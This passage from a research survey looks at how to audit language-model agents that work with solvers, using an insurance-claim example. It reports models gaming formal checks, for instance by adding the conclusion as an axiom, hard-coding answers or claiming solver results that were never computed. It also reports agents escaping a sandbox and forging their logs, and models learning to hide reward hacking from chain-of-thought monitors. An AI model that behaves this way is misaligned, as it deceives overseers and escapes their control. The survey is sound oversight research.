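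A wrong formulation often produces no warning. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an interpreter executes a wrong program just as it would a right one. In an early example from *LLM+P*, GPT-4 described an arrangement of blocks in PDDL, but it made up the term "empty" and left out the fact that one block was on the table. A planner would normally reject an undefined term, but if a fact is missing, it may solve a different problem.

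*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models formalise real contracts, so it is the closest study to the insurance example. The task was to decide whether a statement follows from a clause in a non-disclosure agreement. If P is the clause and H the statement, H follows from P if "P and not H" is impossible, and P contradicts H if "P and H" is impossible. Otherwise the label is neutral. Five models translated the texts into logic, and a solver called Z3 tested whether each combination was possible.

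The solver's verdict matched the human label in 74.5% of cases with translations by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 42% to 60% with the other four models. Z3's deductions are sound, so most of the errors must come from the translations, including some that never ran. In one case, a model translating a clause about returning materials on request added permissions and continuing obligations that the clause did not contain. Some labels were also debatable, since two annotators agreed on only 81% of them.

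A translator often has to add something. One clause in the study lets the recipient use information only "for the purpose for which it was disclosed". A lawyer might conclude that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, but in strict logic that follows only if someone adds the assumption that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. The kitchen claim has the same kind of gap, because someone has to decide what staining on a cabinet floor implies about the age of a leak. The insurer's event log proves that the claim passed the 14-day rule, but it doesn't show why the model recorded a sudden leak instead of a gradual one.

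### Repairing a specification until it runs

Many systems send error messages from the symbolic component back to the model so it can try again. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, built such a loop for planning. A validator checks the file the model wrote, and a planner then searches for a plan. If either step fails, the system turns the diagnosis into instructions for a small change, and the model revises the file. The loop ends when the planner finds a plan or after five rounds.

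In their example, the file for a delivery problem lists the right package, truck and destination, but omits the fact that two places are connected. The truck can't move, so no plan exists. The feedback identifies the missing connection, the model adds it, and the planner succeeds. This repair is right only if the original description mentioned the connection. In the benchmark it would have mentioned it, because a program generated each description from a correct file. But the planner doesn't receive the description, so it would also produce a plan if the model had invented the connection.

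Most of the improvement in the study came from training. The planner solved 9.7% of the syntactically valid files written by Llama 3.1 8B before training, 80.1% after training, and 80.7% with both training and the feedback loop. The loop helped OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B more, raising the figure from 29.7% to 37.6%, but the average overlap between the facts in its files and those in the correct files rose only from 29.2% to 31.5%. The repairs may still have been correct, since a file that lacks a single fact already overlaps almost completely with the correct one. The paper's comparison of the resulting plans would be a better test, but several of its scores exceed the share of files the planner could solve, which shouldn't be possible when every correct file has a solution.

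*Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that a specification can run and still be wrong. When Logic-LM used GPT-4 on logic questions from a law school admission test, 32.6% of the problems yielded a program that ran, and 60.0% of those programs gave the right answer. Overall accuracy was therefore 19.6% (0.326 × 0.600).

Their own method has the model write up to 20 programs for each question, discards those for which the solver finds no possible answer or more than one, and takes a majority vote among the rest. With GPT-4, discarding these programs raised accuracy from 45% to 78%. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) describes a related check, which tries to prove "False" from the model's axioms. If the proof succeeds, the axioms contradict one another, and any statement would follow from them.

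Newer models make fewer such mistakes. With DeepSeek-R1, Ni and colleagues' method reached 93.8%, compared with 83.0% for an ordinary chain of thought. With Kimi-K2.5, both methods scored about 95%. For the strongest models, a solver may add little accuracy on puzzles like these, and the main reason to use one is that others can check its work.

These checks can find a specification that is contradictory or ambiguous, but not one that is merely false. A fact list with "under 14 days" and one with "over 14 days" both pass, because each is consistent and leads to exactly one result.

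A repair loop could even introduce the error. Suppose the insurer's rule program accepts only "under 14 days" or "over 14 days". The model correctly writes "unknown", and the program rejects the list. The controller passes the error message back to the model, which changes the entry to "under 14 days", and the program runs. An auditor could discover the change from an event log that included the rejected list, but not from the final list alone. The insurer could prevent this by letting the program accept "unknown" and refer such claims to an adjuster.

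### Programs that contain the answer

A model can also write a program that computes nothing. If it decides that a claim is valid and then writes a program that only prints "eligible", the printed answer follows from the program, but the only written reasons for it are in the chain of thought. As with any chain of thought, those may or may not be the real reasons.

Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, looked for such programs in 2,000 responses from three reasoning models. The problems included scheduling meetings, logic puzzles and stacking blocks, and the instructions told the models to leave the solving to the program. In 85% of the responses, the model still tried or ruled out possible values in its chain of thought, and in 77% it stated a complete answer there before writing the program.

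Most programs then worked out the answer again. Of the 1,791 that ran, 163 (9%) took something from the answer in the chain of thought, according to a judge model that agreed with nearly all of a small set of reference labels. These 163 programs were of three kinds:

- 47 printed an answer they had not computed. GPT-OSS-120B wrote 40 of these for a single type of problem.
- 88 computed an answer, but with some of the decisions already written in.
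- 28 searched for an answer in an order that led to the one already chosen, for example by trying friends in the order in which the chain of thought had planned to meet them.

When the chain of thought gave a wrong answer, none of the 19 programs that just printed that answer were right, but 32% of the 84 programs that computed their own answer were. When the chain of thought was right, at least 93% of the programs of every kind gave a correct result. Checking results therefore can't distinguish a program that solves the problem from one that repeats a lucky or well-reasoned guess. Programs that compute their own answer aren't fully independent of the chain of thought either. Of those 84 programs, 37 reached the same wrong answer as the chain of thought, and the model may have used the same misreading of the problem in both.

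Warnings in the prompt reduced this duplicate solving by only about a quarter. Amonkar and colleagues got a much larger reduction by replacing the names, times and places in the scheduling problems with placeholders and supplying the real values only when the program ran. The amount of text devoted to solving fell by 97%, with no loss of accuracy.

*Agent Behavior as Code* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different safeguard for agents whose behaviour is written as a program. While writing the program, the model also proposes variants of the task, and the system rejects the program if its behaviour doesn't change appropriately across them. A program that only prints "eligible" would fail if a variant involved a six-week leak.

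Neither remedy fits the insurer's model well. Placeholders would hide the values in the documents, which the model has to read. The insurer's staff wrote the policy rules, so the model can't put an answer into those, but it could put one into the fact list. It could decide to pay the claim and then enter "under 14 days" because that entry leads to payment. The list would then work like a program that prints an answer chosen in advance, though each line would look like a finding. Testing the rule program on variants wouldn't reveal this, because the program responds correctly to every list it receives.

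### What a checked proof certifies

The strictest symbolic component is a proof checker such as Lean, which verifies every step of a proof. If a proof passes, the theorem follows from the axioms. But a model could prove "the claim is covered" by adding that statement as an axiom, and Lean would accept the proof.

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested whether models cheat when translating problems into formal logic. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had to translate 303 logic problems from English into Lean and prove or refute the conclusions. When a model did the translation and the proof together, 87% to 99% of its files passed Lean's checks, and the study found no sign of systematic cheating. When the models couldn't find a proof, they usually reported the failure, even if the prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

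The results were worse when one call wrote the axioms and another wrote the proof. The prompt for the second call prohibited changes to the axioms, but GPT-5 added new ones in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues analysed further, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. These additions are easy to detect by comparing the two files. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms at the second stage, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise at the first, and comparing the files cannot detect that error.

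In one problem, a premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proper proof needs a rule connecting medals won at a place with medals won at the event held there. DeepSeek-R1 instead translated the premise as a statement about the Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. The proof passed, the answer was right, and the judge model missed the mistranslation. But DeepSeek-R1 had written in its chain of thought that this reading "would make the theorem trivial", so the unchecked text was a better guide here to what had happened than the checked proof.

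A checked proof shows that the theorem is true if the axioms are. It doesn't show whether the axioms match the original premises, why the model chose those axioms, or how it found the proof. The model's reasons and the way it found the proof don't affect whether the theorem is true, but they matter to an auditor who wants to know what led the insurer's model to its assumption about the leak.

### Reporting the result

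After the solver finishes, a model usually puts the result into words. Huang and Deng tested this step with five open models of 8 to 20 billion parameters. Under neutral conditions, four always reported the solver's verdict correctly, and Llama 3.1 8B got it wrong in 4 of 240 cases. Under pressure to give a different answer, Llama contradicted the verdict 62% of the time, Qwen 2.5 14B 23% and Gemma 3 12B 17%, while gpt-oss-20B never did. The fifth model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, tried to solve the problems again and ran out of time. Misleading text in the material could also reverse a model's conclusion, and some of the reversed answers quoted the correct verdict before stating the opposite.

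A model may also present a verdict as the solver's when no solver has run. Wang and colleagues prompted their five models to classify each contract statement by running the solver on the formal translation, but the models had no solver output. GPT-OSS-120B answered "follows" or "contradicts" in 15.3% of cases where the real solver returned "neutral". Qwen2.5-72B did so in 52.5%, or 28.6% when invalid translations are excluded. An event log would expose this, as it would o3's invented Python runs.

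Yet all five models matched the human labels more often than the real solver did. Claude, for instance, scored 83.0% against the solver's 74.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute such gains to the models filling in assumptions that the translations lacked. Letting the model overrule the solver may therefore improve the answers, but the formal record then no longer explains them.

Huang and Deng recommend that the controller give the user the solver's conclusion without passing it through a model. The insurer could do this for the line "eligible, 7,900 euros". It would still have to explain the decision to pay, because the model makes it. The insurer could also have the controller pay every eligible claim automatically, which would take that decision away from the model. The outcome would then depend entirely on the fact list, and therefore on how the model came to write "under 14 days".

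## How can the cause of an action be found in a loop of models and programs?

The entry "under 14 days" doesn't stay in the fact list. The insurer's controller stores it, programs read it, and later model calls receive it again as if someone had established it. An investigator could check each part of the system separately and find little wrong with most of them. Suppose the second invoice, for the floor, comes to 3,100 euros, and an adjuster later finds that the joint had been leaking for six weeks, so the policy covered neither invoice. The second payment came about like this:

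1. The model reads the claim file and writes "under 14 days", although no document gives a starting date.
2. The controller saves the entry in the claims database and runs the rule program, which returns "eligible, 7,900 euros".
3. The model reads this result and pays.
4. The controller compacts the history. The summary includes "short leak, confirmed by plumber".
5. The second invoice arrives. The controller gives the model the invoice, the summary and the database record, but not the plumber's report, because its code attaches reports only to new claims.
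6. The model writes that the database and the plumber agree on a short leak. The rule program returns "eligible, 3,100 euros", and the model pays.

The chain of thought in round 6 could be faithful, since the model had two statements about the leak in its input and may well have relied on both. But both statements came from its own guess in round 1, and nothing in the input showed this. One had passed through a database and come back as environment output, so it looked like an independent record. The payment also depended on a line of the controller's code that the model never saw and so couldn't have mentioned. Running the system again may not reproduce the mistake, because the program that runs the model picks tokens partly by chance, and the model might write "unknown" next time.

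Small error rates compound in such a system. If an agent writes 20 records and each is right with probability 0.98, the chance that all of them are right is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

if the errors are independent. For 100 records it is 13%. To have a 95% chance of 20 correct records, the insurer would need each one to be right with a probability of about 0.997. In a loop, errors are often not independent, because later entries repeat earlier ones. Depending on how the errors are related, the chance that all 20 are right could be anywhere from 0.60, if no two errors ever occur together, to 0.98, if the records are always right or wrong together. In that last case agreement between the records is no evidence that they are right.

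Many errors also do no harm. *VERSE* (2026), which describes a system for improving agents' controllers, planted single faults in runs that had succeeded, and only 35.7% of the faults made the run fail. The failure rate was 44% to 50% for faults in tool calls, logic and edits, and 6.7% for faults in the context. An investigator who finds a mistake in the record still has to show that it affected the outcome.

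### Two controllers with readable parts

Giving the language model a small job with readable output makes a loop easier to inspect. *Neuro-Symbolic Control with Large Language Models for Language-Guided Spatial Tasks* (Ali, Saglain and colleagues, 2025) does this in a simulation where a red marker has to end up right of, left of, above or below a blue one. At each step, the language model receives the instruction and the markers' positions and outputs one of four symbols, each standing for one of these relations. A small neural network takes the symbol and the positions and moves the red marker a limited distance. The loop repeats until the marker is in place or time runs out.

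A log of this system would contain one symbol per step. If the instruction was "right of" and the log contains "left of", the investigator has found a mistake, which Ali and colleagues acknowledge the network can't correct. The log would not show why the model chose the symbol or how the network turned it into a movement. It also would not explain every failure, since the marker still failed to reach its place in 6 of 20 "right of" runs when Ali and colleagues supplied the correct symbol at every step. They describe the design as interpretable but did not test whether it helps anyone find a fault.

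Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026) gave language models more control and also had them explain their actions. Five models controlled the temperature in a 50 by 50 by 60 cm box. Once a minute, each model received the current, outside and target temperatures. It returned a short written reason, a heater setting between 0 and 1, and a command to switch the fan on or off. Qwen-3 14B stayed within 0.09 °C of the target on average. When the instructions made low heater use the first priority, Mistral 7B almost stopped heating, tried to control the temperature with the fan, and missed the target by 6.5 °C on average.

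A reader can catch contradictions because the reason, the action and the measured temperature appear side by side. The smallest models sometimes correctly wrote that the temperature was on target and nothing needed to change, then switched on the fan. The two largest models always acted in line with their stated reasons, but this does not show that their actions depended on those reasons. Østensen and colleagues note that the reasons may not be faithful, and they did not change a reason to see whether the action changed.

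In another experiment, two of the models could try out plans in a physics simulation before acting. They controlled the temperature more smoothly when they had the simulation. It could also help an investigator, because each call records a plan the model considered and the temperatures the program predicted for it. These records show some of the model's options, which an ordinary log of actions does not.

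### Event logs and labels of origin

The insurer could reconstruct the second payment only if the log included, besides the model's messages, the exact input of every model call, the versions of the model and the controller's code, and the contents of the database before and after each round. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies a rule from software debugging, which is to record every input that could vary, so that the ordinary code can run again exactly as before, and to treat the model's output as the only part that may differ.

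The agent must also be unable to change the log. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR's investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators found that the agents had looked for ways to forge, edit or delete the transcripts, and that about 7% of those they evaluated contained small successful forgeries.

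Even a complete and genuine log can leave it unclear where a statement came from. The controller could attach a label of origin to each entry and keep it there whenever a program copies the entry:

- value: under 14 days
- written by: model, round 1
- copied by: claims database, round 2
- source passage: none

With this label, the model's input in round 6 would at least have shown that the database was repeating the model's own guess. The compaction summary would need labels too, though the source checks of Min and Chen can partly substitute for them.

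*TRACE* (2026) includes test cases that show how useful it can be to find the exact origin of a failure. In one, an agent follows an outdated instruction file that allows the standard payment process for invoices under 50,000 dollars, although current policy sets the limit at 25,000. The agent therefore bypasses the procurement department when it handles an invoice for 45,000 dollars. At two later steps, it also ignores a flag requiring a procurement review and a notice that approval is pending. Someone who saw only those later steps might conclude that the agent disregards warnings. The test case traces the failure to one section of the instruction file, which someone can then correct.

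The controller handles the messages, so it can reliably label who wrote each entry, but it can't identify which part of a model's input led to a particular sentence. If the model fills in the "source passage" itself, that line is just another account written by the model. The model might name the plumber's report when the broker's email was the deciding factor.

### Running it again with one change

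Replay can test such an influence directly. The investigator restores the state of the system just before a given step, changes one thing, and lets the run continue. Shah describes five possible changes:

- have the same model make the decision at that step again
- force a particular action
- replace the result of a tool call
- edit the history
- switch to a different model from that step on

Each continuation involves chance, so the investigator repeats it many times and compares how often the bad outcome occurs.

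The first of these changes introduces no outside text, which is an advantage because Macar and colleagues found that models often resist sentences they didn't write. However, redrawing one step also redraws everything after it. Suppose the investigator redraws round 1 a hundred times and the insurer wrongly pays the second invoice in 60 of those runs, compared with all 100 when only later rounds are redrawn. If the model had opened the documents in an arbitrary order before round 1, redrawing that choice would also give about 60 wrong payments, because it would redraw round 1 as well. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which redrawing still has a clear effect, which here is round 1, five rounds before the payment under investigation.

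To find out whether the broker's email mattered in round 1, the investigator removes it from the file and reruns the round. If the model writes "under 14 days" in 60 of 100 runs with the email and 35 of 100 without, the difference is 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 to 38. With only 20 runs of each kind and the same proportions, the interval would run from about −5 to 55, so the email might have had no effect. The test measures how the model tends to behave with this file, so it can't prove that the email changed the outcome of the one run that led to the payment.

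Sometimes two steps cause a failure only together. Suppose the insurer pays wrongly only if the fact list is wrong and the model also fails to ask for more evidence, and each mistake recurs 30% of the time when the step is redrawn. Redrawing either step alone lowers the chance of a wrong payment from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.4, although redrawing both steps lowers the chance by only 0.91, to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The Shapley value, a method of dividing credit, averages each step's effect over the two possible orders of redrawing them:

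½ × [(1 − 0.3) + (0.3 − 0.09)] = 0.455

The two shares now add up to 0.91. Shah tried the method on an artificial case with the same total. The two steps that mattered got shares of 0.44 and 0.45, and a third that didn't matter got about 0.

*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a more lenient test. A model proposes several corrections to a step, and the system re-runs whatever depends on that step. The step counts as responsible if at least one correction turns failure into success. This helps find a repair, but the more corrections the model proposes, the more steps will count as responsible, so the score is a weaker guide to what caused the failure.

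Shah validated the method only on artificial cases with known causes, so it is unclear how well it works on real agents. It also requires simulated tools, since an investigator can't repeat a real bank transfer a hundred times. Models that providers host may give different outputs for the same input even at their most predictable setting, whereas a model on the investigator's own machine can reproduce a run exactly. With OpenAI's newer models, changing an earlier message can also remove the original reasoning from the input, which would make it harder to attribute a different output to the changed message. Finally, the method only works if the model is still available. According to Henry, METR could not query the main model in the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI stated that its own researchers couldn't either.

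The cause may also lie outside the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends changing the agent, the controller or the environment separately and checking whether the failure persists. If the insurer changed the controller's code to send the plumber's report with every invoice, and the model then asked for a starting date in round 6, the easiest repair would be to the code rather than the model.

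### Finding the faulty step by reading

Replay takes many runs, so researchers have also tried having a language model read the log of a failed run and identify the faulty step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced this as a research problem called failure attribution. It defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success.

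The Who&When benchmark has 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling them, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They chose the labels by reading, without running the corrected versions. The best automatic method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the exact step in only 14.2%.

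In *DeFA* (October 2026), Deng, Zheng and colleagues tested three much newer models on the same failures. Their program first identifies which earlier results each step used, then follows these connections from suspicious steps to the failure. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* when comparing two lists at step 16, and step 19 gave five shared films instead of six. The program traced the error to step 16.

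| Model and method | Right agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| GLM-5.2, DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whole log at once | 62.5% | 14.7% | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeFA | 68.5% | 48.9% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, whole log at once | 62.0% | 15.8% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, DeFA | 70.7% | 50.0% | 69.0% |

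Given the whole log at once, even these newer models rarely name the exact step. They do better with another method that Zhang and colleagues proposed, in which the model repeatedly chooses which half of the remaining log contains the mistake. This method found the exact step in 31.5% to 37.5% of cases, depending on the model, still well behind DeFA. A model that reads the whole log at once does usually get within three steps of the mistake, and with DeepSeek this approach does so slightly more often than DeFA. A person could use such an answer as a starting point, but the difference between neighbouring steps can still matter a great deal, since one may be the plumber's report and the next the model's reading of it.

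Scores are much higher on a later benchmark, Who&When Pro, where DeFA with GLM-5.2 found the exact step in 80.3% of 300 text-based runs. The benchmark's failures come from instructing an agent to commit an error at a chosen step. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that such errors can be recognized by their wording. In two of the benchmark's systems, a simple word-counting classifier that read the reasoning of one step at a time found 95% and 100% of the faulty steps. It never compared a step with the rest of the run, so it couldn't have checked whether the step was wrong.

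On another benchmark that mixes planted and natural failures, a similar classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The failures in Who&When are natural, so around 50% is probably a better guide than 80% to what an investigator could expect from DeFA.

Missing steps are especially hard to locate. When *VERSE* planted a fault that made an agent stop too early, the model diagnosing the run always placed the fault one message too late. More generally, it identified the kind of failure much more reliably than its location. A model's raw activations are not an easy alternative, because *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that they separate root-cause steps from other steps only weakly.

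All these methods start from a known failure. If the kitchen claim had been valid but the insurer had paid it because of the broker's email, there would be no failed run in which to look for a faulty step. An auditor looking for favouritism would need to replay the run or compare many claims with and without such emails.

### What people can find in written reasoning

A person at the insurer may eventually have to read some of this material. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested whether a more structured presentation helps. Fifty participants read GPT-5's solutions in six formats. Some solutions were correct, while others contained one error that the researchers had planted.

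| Format | Found the faulty step | False alarms on correct solutions | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A series of subproblems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |

Participants liked the format with a plan best, but were far worse at finding errors in it than in a plain chain of thought. They most often named the series of subproblems as the best format for locating errors, yet they raised the most false alarms with it. Each person judged one solution per format in this part of the study, so the gap in false alarms may reflect the answers of only about three people. The gap in finding errors between the plan and the plain chain of thought is much larger.

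Participants also disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 depending on the format, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Du and colleagues had found that language models are poor at picking out the steps that matter, and this result suggests that people may not do much better. Both tasks were easier than reading an agent's log, since the solutions averaged about four steps. A planted arithmetic error is also visible in the text, whereas an influence like the broker's email may not be.

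### What the law asks insurers and developers to keep

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Other articles generally require companies to keep these logs for at least six months. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

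The insurer's event log is the kind of record that Article 12 describes. A model's account written after the payment would not be enough, because it isn't an automatic recording. But Article 12 doesn't require reasons, so a log could fully comply without showing why the model wrote "under 14 days". Article 86 gives a separate right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions and the main elements of those decisions, but it sets no test of whether a model's stated reasons are faithful. Probably neither article would apply to the kitchen claim, since the Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but not claims for water damage.

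American state laws on the most advanced models apply to developers, not to companies like the insurer. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that California, New York and Illinois require these developers to report certain safety incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developers must keep. A developer could therefore report an incident on time and still lack the inputs, model version or program state needed for a replay.

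In the *Lawfare* article *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) start from the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. They argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that developers must not make them more capable in ways that make them harder to scrutinise. Their argument is strongest where responsibility depends on why something happened. The insurer's log shows that it paid 11,000 euros it didn't owe, and the insurer can answer for that loss without knowing the model's reasons. But it can't tell from the log alone whether the broker received favourable treatment.

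Someone also has to decide what the evidence means. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* would accept an automated label for a minor, temporary failure, but requires a named person to make the decision if the finding changes a reported result or assigns responsibility to an organization. For the second invoice, that person would have to choose between blaming the model's guess in round 1 and the code that withheld the plumber's report in round 5, since correcting either might have prevented the payment.

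## Do training and model design change how much the record reveals?

The insurer can decide what its controller logs, but how much of the model's reasoning ends up in text depends on how the developer designed and trained the model. In a July 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues, a group of about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations, warned that developers could lose readable reasoning. They called this reasoning a fragile opportunity for AI safety.

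Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final result, so it shapes the chain of thought indirectly, through what the text contributes to that result. Korbak and colleagues point out that a model may therefore still write down an intention to misbehave that training has taught it to keep out of its answers. A monitor, usually another language model that reads the text and flags suspicious cases, can then catch it. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) listed four threats to this kind of monitoring: the text could drift away from readable English, developers could train on its content, other training could affect it indirectly, or models could start reasoning without words.

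### Penalizing what the reasoning says

In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model being trained on programming tasks. The model often cheated, and often wrote in its chain of thought that it was about to. The researchers then added a penalty for such statements. A little training with this penalty reduced the cheating, but after more of it the model still cheated and no longer wrote about it.

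Google has since reported a similar effect in the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In a small training run that put pressure on the written reasoning and was not part of any production model, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so it still mentioned nearly two thirds of them at the end. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused the fall in mentions.

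Grading a model's reasoning during training may do little harm in small amounts. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally done this with several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear sign that their reasoning had become less informative, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough of this grading would make reasoning less informative.

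Some developers may eventually decide to use a training method even if it makes a model's reasoning less revealing. *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, mentions process supervision, which rewards good reasoning steps as well as good results. It might make models safer even if it has this effect.

OpenAI's policy is to avoid such training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that this was the main reason the company hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from customers. If customers had read the text, OpenAI would have come under pressure to supervise it. The displayed summaries that make the insurer's audit harder are therefore partly a way of keeping the original text faithful to the model's reasoning. But Pachocki adds that agents' reasoning is hard to keep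 unsupervised, because it increasingly mixes with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages.

### Measuring what an observer can detect

*Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A record can be monitorable without being faithful. For example, the insurer's model might write that the broker's email is friendly, then justify the payment on other grounds. If the email caused the payment, the account is unfaithful, but a suspicious monitor might still guess the cause correctly. A record can also be faithful without being monitorable, if it reflects the computation accurately in a notation that no observer can follow. Monitorability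 also depends on the observer, so a better monitor can raise it without any change to the model.

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a set of tests for it in December 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how they work. One model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The tests are of three types:

- Intervention: the experimenter changes something in the input, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether this affected the answer.
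- Process: the task has only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps taken.
- Outcome property: the experimenter can check some property of the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

The monitor may see only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or everything. Its score, called g-mean², combines the share of real cases that it catches (the true positive rate, TPR) with the share of innocent cases that it clears (the true negative rate, TNR):

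g-mean² = TPR × TNR

A monitor that catches 80 of 100 payments influenced by a broker's email and clears 90 of 100 uninfluenced payments scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears nothing. One that flips a coin scores about 0.25.

The intervention tests are cue tests with a different scoring rule, and they have the same problem with accidental changes of answer. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of their datasets in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* and added a filter that makes the scores less sensitive to questions where chance affects the answer far more than the hint does. The labels can also be wrong. OpenAI reviewed one test in which the monitor seemed to miss many cases, and found that the monitor and the grader had mostly differed on details such as which file operation needed the user's consent.

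### What models can do without writing

OpenAI also tracks how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what that reasoning contains. Either ability could make the reasoning less informative. Measuring these abilities doesn't measure monitorability, though, because a model may not use them. It may still write everything down when it could solve a problem without writing, and it may never keep a word out of its reasoning unless someone asks.

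Researchers measure the first ability by requiring the model to answer immediately and rating each problem by how long people take to solve it. According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes. No model it had tested before could solve problems that take longer than about 6 minutes.

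*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks to estimate how long a task, measured in human working time, the model can complete half the time without writing out its reasoning. The estimate was probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. It is hard to be more precise because Astra solved nearly every task in the set. The same researchers had used data up to April 2026 to predict that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

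This weakens the argument from necessity for everyday work. The argument still holds for tasks a model can't do without writing, but the length of task it can do without writing has grown several times over. If a kitchen claim takes an adjuster half an hour, a model like Astra might decide it with little or no writing, and any chain of thought it did write could be unnecessary to the decision. This comparison is rough, because minutes of mathematics don't convert neatly into minutes of claims handling. OpenAI has no plans to offer a setting that turns Astra's reasoning off, but a model that doesn't need to write out its reasoning may still write less of it.

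### How well models control what they write

In March 2026, the evidence on the second ability was reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a collection of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs an ordinary test problem with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

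*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* tested whether models could follow instructions about what to write in their reasoning. Thirteen models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. One example was solving a genetics problem without writing "chromosome", which Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed only 5% of the time. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling them they were being monitored raised the scores only slightly.

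Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both reduced it. The control score of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, fell more than tenfold during training on mathematics. This suggested ordinary training might protect the record. Yanda Chen and colleagues had similarly found that rewarding correct results raised disclosure for a while.

Six months later, the picture had changed. Longer texts are harder to control, so OpenAI compared models on chains of thought of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens:

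| Model | Chains of thought that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These figures cover only the question-answering part of the collection, so they aren't directly comparable with the March scores. But the differences between the three models are far too large to be noise, and they appeared for all eight types of instruction. On one physics question, Astra worked out the answer while alternating capital and small letters throughout. When OpenAI told it not to reason about a trivia question, it described a sunlit desk and then answered correctly. The second example is less striking because the question required only recall, so the model didn't need written reasoning to answer it.

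But control doesn't always rise with each generation. Cheng reported in October 2026 that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out before CoT-Control existed, scored higher than all the models then current. Newer Claude models scored lower than older ones. In a post about the March study, Chen, McCarthy and colleagues offer two guesses about why: the newer models had more reinforcement learning, and Anthropic may have trained on the reasoning of older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

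### Which parts of development matter

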